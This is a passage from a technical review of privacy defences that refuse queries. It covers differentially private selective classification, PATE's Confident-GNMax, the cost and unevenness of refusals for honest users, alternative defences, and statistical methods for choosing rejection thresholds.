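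(ε/√M, δ/M).

With five models and a total ε of 1, each model must train with an ε of about 0.45. That requires more noise, so each model is less accurate.

SCTD gets something like an ensemble from a single training run. It saves the model at intervals and, for each query, checks how often the saved versions give a different label from the final model. Differences late in training count for more. If the weighted total is too high, the system rejects the query.

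#### How many queries the model can still answer

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether a private model could match the accuracy of a non-private one by rejecting queries on which it was unsure. They trained image classifiers on four datasets at three privacy levels. For each, they measured the highest coverage (the share of queries answered) at which accuracy on the answered queries equalled that of a non-private model answering every query.

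| Images | SCTD, ε = 7 | SCTD, ε = 3 | SCTD, ε = 1 | Softmax response, ε = 1 | Deep ensembles, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 86% | 84% | 73% | 65% | 61% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 78% | 72% | 59% | 49% | 22% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 93% | 83% | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | below 30% | 20% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Refusing a moderate share of queries can recover the lost accuracy when the task is easy and ε is 3 or 7. At ε = 1, the traffic sign classifier would have to refuse 70% of queries, and the CIFAR-10 classifier almost all of them. Deep ensembles did especially badly at ε = 1, as expected, because they split the privacy budget.

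Private training makes the model less accurate, so there are more errors to catch, and it also makes errors harder to recognise. Rabanser and colleagues showed this with 1,000 points in one cluster and a single distant point from another class. Without differential privacy, the model classified the distant point correctly. At ε = 7, 3 and 1 it got the point wrong, and its confidence in the wrong label rose as ε fell. A rule that rejects low-confidence queries would therefore be least likely to catch the error where privacy was strongest.

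To separate the two effects, they compared each classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy a but always refuses its wrong answers first. At coverage c, the ideal classifier's selective accuracy is

- 1 if c ≤ a,
- a/c if c > a.

An ideal rule would reject wrong answers first, so a model that is 80% accurate could answer 80% of queries without error, or 90% of them with 89% accuracy. Plotting accuracy against the share of queries answered gives a curve for each rule, and the average gap between the real and ideal curves measures how badly the real rule ranks the model's answers. For softmax response on CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.019 without differential privacy, 0.105 at ε = 7 and 0.205 at ε = 1.

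*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis, repeats the example with the distant point and draws the same conclusion, so it is not independent evidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) does not deal with privacy, but it divides the shortfall of abstaining classifiers into five parts, including ranking error. The confident mistake about the distant point looks like a ranking error. If so, moving the threshold won't help much, because the model is more confident in some wrong answers than in many right ones.

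### Rejecting without consensus: PATE

In the examples so far, the operator has had to choose between accuracy and privacy. Refusals can improve both in a training method called Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). The developer divides the private data into separate parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on labels for public examples, and a student model learns from those labels. Users can query only the student.

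Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, added a rule for refusing to label an example when the teachers disagree. Their procedure, Confident-GNMax, has three steps:

1. Count the teachers' votes for each label.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the highest count. If the result is below a threshold T, return ⊥, and the student discards the example.
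3. Otherwise, add new Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂ to every count and return the label with the highest total.

Each private record belongs to only one teacher, so it can change the highest count by at most one. The experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, used 250 teachers, with T = 200 and σ₁ = 150. An example with 240 votes for one label passes the check 60.5% of the time. If one of those teachers changes its vote, the probability falls to 60.3%. For any example, a single record can change the chance of a refusal by at most 0.27 percentage points, so r1 and r0 are almost equal. Without the noise, one vote could decide whether a query was refused, and a refusal could reveal that vote.

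#### Adding up the privacy cost

Every noisy decision uses some of the privacy budget. Papernot and colleagues keep count with Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes it easy to add up the cost of many Gaussian steps. It has an adjustable parameter λ, which must be greater than 1. Each threshold check costs at most λ/(2σ₁²), and each answer costs at most a further λ/σ₂². The second cost has no 2 in the denominator because one changed vote lowers one count and raises another. If the total is R, the ordinary guarantee is

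ε = R + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1),

and the developer uses the value of λ that gives the smallest ε.

Refusing a query therefore still adds to the privacy loss. In the largest experiment, the student submitted about 12,000 examples, with σ₁ = 500 and δ = 10⁻⁸. By this formula, the checks alone would give an ε of about 1.35, even if the teachers never gave a label. Because every check adds to the loss, Papernot and colleagues use much more noise for the check than for the answer.

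The cost of an answer is often far below the maximum. If n* is the number of votes for the leading label and nᵢ the number for another label, the probability that noise changes the winner is at most

½ Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ)/(2σ₂)),

where the sum covers all the other labels and erfc is the complementary error function. With σ₂ = 40, a vote of 240 to 10 has about one chance in 40,000 of producing the wrong winner. A vote of 130 to 120 has a 43% chance. In the first case, the system would almost certainly return the same label whether or not any particular record was in the data, so the label reveals very little. In the second, one record matters more.

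On Glyph, a set of 65 million images of 150 printed symbols, standard worst-case accounting would have given ε values of 8.42 and 10.14 for two students, while more detailed accounting gave 2.03 and 0.837. The detailed calculation uses the teachers' private votes, so publishing the resulting ε could leak information. Papernot and colleagues therefore added noise to the published figure too, which increased it by less than half.

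#### Results

The original version of PATE used Laplace noise and labelled every example the student submitted. In the table, "non-private" is the accuracy of a model trained directly on the sensitive data.

| Data | Method | Examples labelled | ε | Student accuracy | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Original | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.1% | 99.2% |
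| MNIST | Confident-GNMax | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Original | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Original | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident-GNMax | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult (census records) | Original | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult (census records) | Confident-GNMax | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | Original | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
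| Glyph | Confident-GNMax | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive-GNMax | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

Confident-GNMax produced a more accurate student with a lower ε on all four datasets. Only part of this improvement came from refusing queries, because Papernot and colleagues also replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise.

Interactive-GNMax also avoids using privacy budget on labels that the student doesn't need. It compares the teachers' votes with the student's predictions and gives a new label only if they differ enough. This more than halved ε on Glyph but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

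#### Why both accuracy and privacy can improve

When hundreds of teachers trained on different data agree, their label is probably right, and no single record can have produced the agreement. The examples that use the most privacy budget are therefore also the most likely to receive a wrong label. Refusing to label them leaves the developer more of the budget for examples that the teachers can label more reliably.

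In the deep ensembles that Rezaei and colleagues studied, strong agreement among the networks was instead a sign of membership, because all the networks had trained on the same records and a single record could influence every vote.

PATE can also refuse many good examples with little harm, because the student can learn from other public examples. In the SVHN experiment, T was 300 although there were only 250 teachers, so even an example with a unanimous vote failed the check about 60% of the time. In a live service, each refusal would leave a user without an answer.

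Teachers tend to disagree about unusual examples, so the student is trained on fewer of them and does worse on rare cases. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the Glyph student remained about seven points below the non-private model partly because some symbols were uncommon and many images had the wrong label.

PATE needs suitable public examples and enough private data to train hundreds of teachers. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists later versions with refined rules for refusing queries, but warns that they all assume honest teachers. If an attacker controls some of the teachers, other attacks can become much stronger.

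The teachers can also answer only a limited number of queries, because each answer uses more of the privacy budget. The student can answer any number without using more of it, and this would still be true if the student rejected queries below a confidence threshold chosen without the private data.

The noisy check would be much harder to apply to a rule like Mirabel's. One teacher's vote is a small part of the total, so moderate noise can hide it. But adding one document to a database can raise the highest similarity from 0.4 to 0.9, and noise large enough to hide that change would also hide the difference between an attack and an ordinary query.

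## What rejection costs honest users

When a service refuses a query, an honest user may lose a correct answer. Selective accuracy doesn't measure this loss because it counts only answered queries.

### Counting the lost answers

If a system receives 10,000 honest queries and would answer 90% of them correctly, the effect of refusing 1,000 depends on how many of those 1,000 it would have answered wrongly.

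| Wrong answers among the 1,000 refused | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no rejection) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90.0% |
| 400 | 8,400 | 600 | 93.3% |
| 100 | 8,100 | 900 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 8,010 | 990 | 89.0% |

A rule that refuses 1,000 low-confidence answers might block 400 wrong ones. Selective accuracy then rises, but users lose 600 correct answers. Refusing 1,000 answers at random, or by another rule unrelated to correctness, would block about 100 wrong ones. Refusing the 1,000 most confident answers might block only 10, which lowers both selective accuracy and the number of correct answers users receive. This is another reason to report coverage alongside selective accuracy.

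The first rule blocks 400 wrong answers and 600 correct ones. If a refusal itself does no harm, the rule benefits users when a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That threshold rises to 9 times for random refusal and 99 times for the rule that refuses confident answers. Fewer errors can seldom justify rules of these last two kinds, so the gain in privacy has to justify them.

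Hendrickx and colleagues describe a measure that counts a query as a success if the system answers it correctly or refuses to give a wrong answer. The four rows of the table score 90%, 88%, 82% and 80.2%. The measure penalises a needless refusal as much as an error, which is too strict for many medical uses. However, an operator cannot inflate the score by refusing everything, since that would score only 10% here.

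In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell malware from harmless internet traffic. Its accuracy was 98% on familiar kinds of traffic, but only 73% when they added kinds it had never seen. They then used a detector called ODIN to refuse traffic that looked unfamiliar. The last column multiplies accuracy by coverage.

| Traffic refused | Accuracy on the rest | Familiar traffic refused | Unfamiliar traffic refused | Correct answers, as a share of all traffic |
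|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| 10% | 79% | 3% | 31% | 71% |
| 30% | 87% | 18% | 66% | 61% |
| 50% | 87% | 41% | 75% | 44% |
| 70% | 83% | 65% | 80% | 25% |

Raising the rejection rate from 30% to 50% did not improve accuracy. The figures imply that about a quarter of the test traffic was unfamiliar, so nearly nine in ten of the extra refusals were of familiar traffic. Another detector, GradBP, kept improving and reached 99% accuracy at a 50% rejection rate, but by then it was refusing a third of the familiar traffic. ODIN did better than GradBP when the task was to recognise eight types of application. The point at which further refusals stop helping therefore depends on the detector and the task.

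### When attacks are rare

On a service with many honest users, attacks will probably make up a far smaller share of queries than in a laboratory test. Suppose that one query in 1,000 is an attack, and that a detector refuses 95% of attack queries and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 queries, it refuses 95 attack queries and 999 honest ones, so under 9% of its refusals are correct. In a test with equal numbers of attack and honest queries, 99% of the same detector's refusals would be correct.

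If a is the share of queries that are attacks, d the detection rate and b the benign rejection rate, then

share of refusals that are justified = ad / (ad + (1 − a)b).

The benign rejection rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the refusals in this example to be justified. An operator who suspended any account after a single refusal would mostly suspend honest users.

Small refusal rates also add up over a session. If each query has an independent 1% chance of refusal, 18% of honest users who send 20 queries will be refused at least once. That share is 2% at a refusal rate of 0.1% and 64% at a rate of 5%.

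Refusals are unlikely to be independent, because the same user tends to ask similar questions. An average refusal rate of 1% could mean that the system refuses 0.5% of queries from 98% of users and 25.5% from the other 2%. Over 20 queries, fewer than one in ten users in the first group would have a query refused, compared with almost everyone in the second.

### Uneven refusals

The honest users who get rejected could easily be people asking about their own records. A patient who asks about her last scan sends the kind of query that Mirabel flags. Someone with a rare condition is more likely to be flagged, because few other records resemble theirs and the closest match stands out more. A classifier also has fewer such cases to learn from, so a confidence threshold may reject them more often.

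The tests of Mirabel and PrivMon give rejection rates for benign queries only by dataset, so they cannot show how often different users are refused. The best evidence on this comes from classifiers that abstain when they are unsure.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested such classifiers on five image and text datasets, chosen because a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In one dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed.

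Refusing more queries raised average accuracy on all five collections, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, refusing half of the queries raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier refused more queries.

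This happens because the model is often confidently wrong about the worst group. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 queries from that group correctly, and 15 of its 20 least confident answers are correct. Refusing those 20 queries lowers the group's accuracy from 60% to 56%. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any refusals, abstaining helped all the groups. But that training requires a group label for each record, which an operator may not have or want to collect.

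Some groups can also get answers less often than others. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) measured this with three models that match images to text. The test images came from Waterbirds, a dataset that places land birds and water birds on both kinds of background. Each model answered only when the difference between its two highest class scores passed a threshold meant to answer 80% of queries. Coverage for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average, depending on the model. If average coverage were exactly 80%, the system would refuse 33% to 42% of that group's images.

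Using only the highest class score narrowed the gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On NICO++, a dataset of images from 60 categories in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. For one model, it was no better than adding random noise to the original score, which also evens out refusals. A score that works well on one dataset may do harm on another, so an operator has to measure coverage and errors for each group.

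A system can reject queries at similar rates across one grouping of users but at different rates across another. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models predicted how school pupils would do on maths questions and abstained in about 20% of cases. Abstention was between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but rose from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The study attributes the rise to harder questions and does not consider it unfair, but older pupils still received fewer predictions. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that confidence-based abstention affects small subgroups more, which checks on a few broad groups can miss.

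Uneven refusals may also be unlawful. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examined UK law using two case studies, on consumer credit and the risk of reoffending. In both, a human decides without the model's prediction when the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If this happens more often to one group, its members face slower and less consistent decisions. Sargeant and colleagues argue that such a threshold could amount to discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though it applies to everyone.

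They prefer to show the uncertain prediction with a warning, which they consider legally safer, though they are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. A privacy defence cannot use this alternative, because an attacker would ignore the warning and read the answer.

### Refusal as a pretext

An institution could also use refusals deliberately to turn people away. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a review so burdensome that they give up. Regulators see few rejections and have little reason to investigate.

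They showed that a lender could build this into a model without making it less accurate. During training, the lender lowers the model's confidence for the targeted group but keeps the correct outcome slightly ahead. In their credit test, the targets were people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. Training aimed for 60% confidence in the correct outcome, so the lender would refuse most of them at any threshold comfortably above that. The model was still right about 94% of the time for this group, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an audit that checked only accuracy would have missed the change.

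The proposed check compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 60% confident, it is right about 60% of the time. An auditor supplies test records, and the lender shows that its model passes by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The proof prevents the lender from inventing confidence scores and keeps the model hidden from the auditor.

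For the credit model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and used 2.8 megabytes of communication per record. For a model that estimates age from photographs, it took 333 seconds and used 1.27 gigabytes per image, so checking 1,000 images would take nearly four days. The check can miss the manipulation if the auditor's records include too few people from the targeted group. A failed check does not prove bad intent, because models can be badly calibrated by accident.

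With a privacy defence, a dishonest operator could instead claim to have refused a query because it looked like a membership test. The calibration check could not expose the lie, because the rejection rule does not have to use the model's confidence. An auditor would have to inspect the rule, or send similar queries on behalf of different groups and compare the refusal rates.

### Defences that answer every query

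Some defences refuse nobody and instead change the system's answers so that they reveal less. *DIFFENCE* (Peng, Naseh and Houmansadr, 2025) alters each image before it reaches the classifier. It adds noise to the image and reconstructs it 30 times with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The system discards any reconstruction that would change the predicted label and returns the confidence scores for one of the others. The classifier never trained on the reconstruction, even if the original was in its training data, so its scores for members and non-members become more alike.

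The tests on three image datasets also included the noise-adding defence MemGuard and two training methods, SELENA and DP-SGD. SELENA trains a classifier on predictions for each record from models that were not trained on that record. DP-SGD, the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy, limits each record's influence on every training step and adds noise.

The table's last column gives the share of attack queries a system would have to refuse to reduce the attack's advantage by the same amount. These figures apply if the system refuses members and non-members equally often, regardless of the answer, and the attacker cannot retry.

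| Defence | Attack accuracy | Change in classifier accuracy (points) | Equivalent refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 0 | 0% |
| MemGuard | 68.2% | 0 | 34% |
| DIFFENCE | 65.4% | 0 | 44% |
| SELENA | 60.9% | −2.1 | 61% |
| DP-SGD | 56.2% | −9.1 | 78% |
| SELENA with DIFFENCE | 55.2% | −2.1 | 81% |

A system that refused queries at random would have to refuse 44% of both attack and honest queries to match DIFFENCE. A detector could match it while refusing far fewer honest queries, but only if it caught 44% of attack queries regardless of whether the target was a member.

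The DIFFENCE result in the table assumes that the operator can tune the defence on known members and non-members. Without such records, attack accuracy was 67.0%. This weaker form still cut the attack's true-positive rate by 64%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, on a set of house-number images. It also left the confidence scores about as well calibrated as before.

DIFFENCE raised the time per image from about 25 to 82 milliseconds, while MemGuard took between 586 and 732. Detectors are not necessarily faster. PrivMon processed two million images a day, or about one every 43 milliseconds, although on different hardware.

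Neighborhood Blending (Zafar, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) changes the confidence scores after the model has produced them. It finds a few training records, usually five, that resemble the query and have the same predicted label, and returns the average of their scores. It picks the records partly at random, using a differentially private method, but the privacy proof covers only this choice, not the scores being averaged.

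The defence cut attack accuracy from 98% to 51% for a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on shopping records, but only from 71% to 62% for a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 images. It never changes the predicted label, but it can make the scores misleading. For a random forest trained on Texas hospital records, confidence in the predicted label moved by an average of 35 percentage points, though models that leaked little needed much smaller changes. A doctor who relies on the score to decide whether to order another test could be worse off than if the model had openly refused to answer.

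Zafar and colleagues describe the delay as low but give no timings. For each query, the system has to compare the input with every training record that has the same predicted label, so the work grows with the size of the dataset.

DIFFENCE and Neighborhood Blending leave the label unchanged, so they don't directly protect against label-only attacks. Rejection may be more useful against these attacks, at least those that send thousands of similar queries. Peng and colleagues suggest combining DIFFENCE with a training method such as SELENA, which offers some protection against label-only attacks.

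Defences applied during training also let the model answer every query. While a model trains on private data, *FISGuard* (2026) passes the inputs through a fixed filter built from public data. Training took only slightly longer than with no defence.

### What rejection has to beat

An undefended model is too weak a baseline for any of these defences, and a badly tuned private model is not much better. Zafar and colleagues compared their defence with two DP-SGD models that an operator would have little reason to choose, since they were 50% and 80% accurate and the undefended model was 93% accurate.

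Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found the same weakness in the original tests of five other defences. None of those tests included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, using so little noise that its formal guarantee became meaningless. The tuned model and the five defences all reached at least 88% accuracy, and the tuned model protected the most vulnerable records against strong attacks better than any of the five did.

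None of the five was a rejection rule, but the result sets a standard for one. Suppose an undefended classifier is 92% accurate and its operator adds a rule that refuses 4% of honest queries, whether or not the answers would have been right. Users then get correct answers to 88.3% of their queries, about as many as from a DP-SGD model that is 88% accurate and refuses no queries. The rejection rule gives users fewer wrong answers, 7.7% instead of 12%. It is the better choice only if it protects members at least as well as DP-SGD, or if it harms users so much less that weaker protection is acceptable.

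DP-SGD does not protect a RAG database, so the natural alternative to rejecting queries is to hide the matching document. Mirabel does this and loses a little accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Refusing the same queries would lose every correct answer they would have received, and would also protect members less against single-query attacks.

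## Choosing the rejection threshold

Suppose that a rejection rule gives more suspicious queries higher scores and refuses those above a threshold, so that lowering the threshold means refusing more. (For a rule that refuses when the model is unsure, the score can be one minus its confidence.) An operator can then choose the threshold in seven steps:

1. Fix the largest acceptable benign rejection rate.
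2. Collect recent queries from honest users and set some of them aside.
3. Calibrate, by using the rest to find the lowest threshold that stays within the limit.
4. Run the strongest available attacks at that threshold and at several higher ones.
5. Choose the threshold at which the attacks do worst, or give up on rejection if none protects members well enough.
6. Confirm the benign rejection rate and the attack results on fresh data.
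7. Monitor refusals in use, and recalibrate when the queries, the model or the private data change.

The limit comes first so that a disappointing attack test doesn't tempt the operator to raise it.

### The limit on benign rejections

An operator could instead assign a penalty to each refusal and use the penalties to set the threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that this penalty is hard to specify in some applications, and describes models that fix a target instead, such as a maximum error rate on the answered queries. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends capping the refusal rate when the main constraint is how quickly people can handle refusals. If a clinic's system receives 10,000 queries a day and its staff can review 50 refusals a day, the cap is 0.5%. If nobody reviews refusals, the operator has to base the cap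 on how much it harms users to go without an answer.

Limiting the rate of benign rejections does not guarantee any particular detection rate for attacks. Hooda and colleagues make this point about detectors that compare queries with earlier ones, where designers usually tune the similarity threshold to a measured false-positive rate. The operator therefore has to measure the detection rate separately.

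### A threshold from costs

Chow gave the classic cost rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Count the harm of a wrong answer as 1 and the harm of a refusal as c. If the model's preferred label is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so refusing is cheaper when 1 − p exceeds c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rule as

reject if the highest class probability ≤ 1 − c.

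If a refusal does a fifth as much harm as a wrong answer, the model should refuse whenever its confidence is 80% or lower.

Chow's rule limits errors, and a low-confidence rule usually makes membership inference easier. The same reasoning also gives a rule for detecting attacks. Let a be the share of queries that are attacks, and let K be the harm of a missed attack, measured in false rejections. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the query's score is for an attack than for an honest query. Rejecting is cheaper when

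L > (1 − a)/(aK).

If 0.001 of queries are attacks and a missed attack is as harmful as 500 false rejections, the system should reject a query when L exceeds 999/500, or about 2. A query at that threshold still has a 99.8% chance of having come from an honest user, but rejecting it is justified because a missed attack is so much more harmful than a false rejection.

The threshold depends heavily on two numbers that few operators know. If one query in 10,000 is an attack, the threshold rises to about 20. If one in 100 is an attack, it falls to about 0.2, and the system would refuse many queries that look more like honest ones than like attacks.

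The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate too. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the model's probabilities are estimates, and prefer a method that uses measured error rates. For attack detection, this means plotting the share of attack queries caught against the share of benign queries refused. The slope of that curve equals L. With the figures above, the operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as refusing one more percentage point of benign queries means catching at least two more percentage points of attack queries.

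Both versions count every rejected attack query as harm avoided. That is reasonable if the system refuses queries about members and non-members equally often, as it might under a rule based only on the query's wording. If the rates differ, an attacker can infer membership from the refusal itself.

### A threshold from a fitted distribution

An operator can also assume that benign scores follow a known distribution and calculate the threshold from it. Mirabel's Gumbel threshold, which works this way, needs no sample of benign queries, and the system recomputes it for every query from the current database. But the actual false-positive rate can be far from the target. Choi and colleagues aimed for 5% and flagged about a quarter of benign queries on two of their three collections.

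Fitting one normal distribution to all similarity scores can set a threshold that rejects more honest queries than intended. For example, suppose that 95% of honest queries are broad questions whose similarity to the closest document averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The other 5% ask about a single record and average 0.70, with the same standard deviation. An operator who fits one normal distribution to all the scores gets a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.066. For a 1% rejection rate, the fitted curve gives a threshold of 0.664. At that threshold, the system would refuse 3.9% of honest queries, including 76% of those about a single record.

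The error is in the tail, where the threshold has to be, though the curve may fit well everywhere else. A normality test on a typical query wouldn't detect the error.

### A threshold from ranked benign scores

The conformal method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The operator scores n benign queries, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the target rate. For a 1% rate and 999 scores, the threshold is the 990th score. The system rejects any query that scores higher.

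If a new honest query comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th when added to them. The system rejects it only if it ranks in the top ten, which happens 1% of the time. In the example with broad and specific questions, the threshold would be near 0.742 instead of 0.664.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new queries would not change their joint probability. Exchangeability fails if users start to ask different questions, or if the calibration queries come from staff testing the system. It also fails if the operator calibrates on the scoring model's training records, because a classifier's confidence is usually higher on those.

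#### Unlucky calibration

The 1% rate is an average over all the sets of 999 queries that the operator might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the actual rate, which here is Beta(10, 990). The actual rate exceeds 1% in about 46% of cases and 1.5% in about 7%. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates, a calibration set with unusually low scores biases all later decisions towards rejection, so an operator who collects one will refuse too many honest queries for as long as the threshold stays in place.

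In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) set a threshold for each of 1,000 simulated datasets so that the measured false-positive rate was at most 5%. The true rate was below 5% for only about half of the datasets, and cross-validation did no better.

Their remedy is to use a higher rank. The chance that the true rate exceeds α when the threshold is the k-th of n benign scores is at most

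v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n and the sum runs from j = k to n. The operator picks the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, still use the same procedure.

| Benign scores | Rank for an average rate of 1% | Actual rate in 90% of calibrations | Rank for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% | Average rate at that rank |
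|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99th | 0.05–3.0% | not possible | – |
| 999 | 990th | 0.5–1.6% | 995th | 0.5% |
| 9,999 | 9,900th | 0.8–1.2% | 9,916th | 0.84% |

With 999 scores, the safer rank halves the average benign rejection rate, so the system also catches fewer attacks. A larger sample reduces this loss. An operator with a hard limit on refusals, such as one set by a contract, should use the safer rank. If the limit is only a rough preference, the ordinary rank is enough.

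#### Attacks among the "benign" queries

Real traffic may already contain membership tests. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found on nine datasets that such contamination usually makes a detector too lenient, because the hidden attacks' high scores raise the threshold. If five of the 999 queries are attacks that score higher than every benign query, a threshold at the 990th score rejects about 0.5% of benign queries instead of 1%.

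Deleting the most suspicious queries causes the opposite error. If all 999 queries are benign and the operator removes the ten highest-scoring ones before calibrating, the benign rejection rate rises to about 1.9%. Bashari and colleagues instead have someone label a small number of the highest-scoring queries, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed attacks.

Labelling works less well against attacks that consist of natural questions, since a reviewer may be unable to tell them from a doctor's. Bashari and colleagues also assume that nobody is manipulating the calibration data. An attacker who knows when the operator collects it could send many high-scoring queries to raise the threshold and then attack. The operator can reduce this risk by collecting calibration queries from users whose identity it has checked, provided that they ask the same kinds of questions as everyone else.

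### Why refusing more can reveal more

Calibration gives the lowest threshold that honest users can tolerate. That threshold needs to be tested against attacks before use, because a higher one may protect members better, even though it refuses fewer attack queries, or none may protect them well.

In this example, a system gives one of two answers to an attack query. It gives the first answer 80% of the time if the target is a member and 20% of the time if not, and otherwise gives the second. Without a defence, the attacker's advantage is 0.60. The table shows three thresholds, again with invented figures. The formula for one query gives the advantage at each threshold, assuming that the decision to refuse does not depend on which answer the system would have given.

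| Benign rejection rate | r1 | r0 | Attacker's best advantage | Chance that a refused target is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no rejection) | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | – |
| 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 89% |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 73% |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 53% |

The last column assumes that half of the targets are members. Without a defence, the first answer would make membership 80% likely. A refusal at the 0.1% threshold is therefore stronger evidence of membership than any answer would be without the defence, because the few queries the system refuses are mostly about members.

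As the threshold falls, the system at first refuses mainly queries about members, and the gap between r1 and r0 widens. Later it also refuses most queries about non-members, and the gap closes. An attacker learns nothing from refusals if the system refuses every query or none, so refusals are most informative at some threshold in between. An operator should therefore test many thresholds. For example, rejection rates of 0.60 for members and 0.10 for non-members, which might occur between the 0.1% and 1% thresholds, would also give an advantage of 0.64.

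The rule that weighs missed attacks against false rejections would not account for the attacker becoming better at finding members at the 0.1% threshold. Suppose 100,000 queries include 100 attacks, half of them about members, and each missed attack counts as 500 false rejections. Without a defence, the total harm is equivalent to 50,000 false rejections. At the 0.1% threshold, it falls to about 38,850 because the system refuses 22 or 23 of the attack queries.

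#### Which threshold to choose

If the limit on refused honest queries is 0.1%, the operator should not use this rule. With a limit of 1%, the attacker's advantage falls only from 0.60 to 0.52, a small benefit for refusing one honest query in 100. The 5% threshold offers real protection against a single query, but most honest users who send 20 queries would have at least one refused. That might be acceptable in an archive, where users can ask a librarian instead, but hardly in a hospital ward at night, where staff may have no one else to ask.

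Even at 5%, there is some exposure that the average does not show. The system answers only 3% of attack queries about members but 15% of those about non-members, so an answer suggests that the target is not a member. If the system gives the second answer, as it does for 12% of non-members, the attacker can be 95% sure that the target is not a member. Whether this matters depends on the data. For a register of vaccinated staff, revealing that someone is not listed could be as damaging as revealing that they are.

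The test also has to cover the whole attack, including every question the attacker asks about a record. If an attacker asks 30 questions about each document and the system decides on each independently, the attacker could gain an advantage of 0.79 at the 5% threshold just by counting refusals, compared with about 0.42 for five questions and 0.12 for one. The leak is smaller if refusals about the same document come in clusters, but an operator who tested only single questions would still underestimate it badly.

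### How many queries the tests need

Once the operator has chosen a threshold, a fresh sample of honest queries should confirm the benign rejection rate. A sample with no refusals does not prove that the rate is zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, which deals with small medical trials, gives the exact upper limit when an event never occurs in n cases. At 95% confidence it is

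1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 50 queries is refused, the true refusal rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, it takes 299 queries without a refusal to support a rate below 1%, and 2,995 to support one below 0.1%.

A sample of 299 is also a strict test. A system with a true refusal rate of 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, would refuse at least one of the 299 queries 78% of the time. A larger sample can allow a few refusals at the same confidence level.

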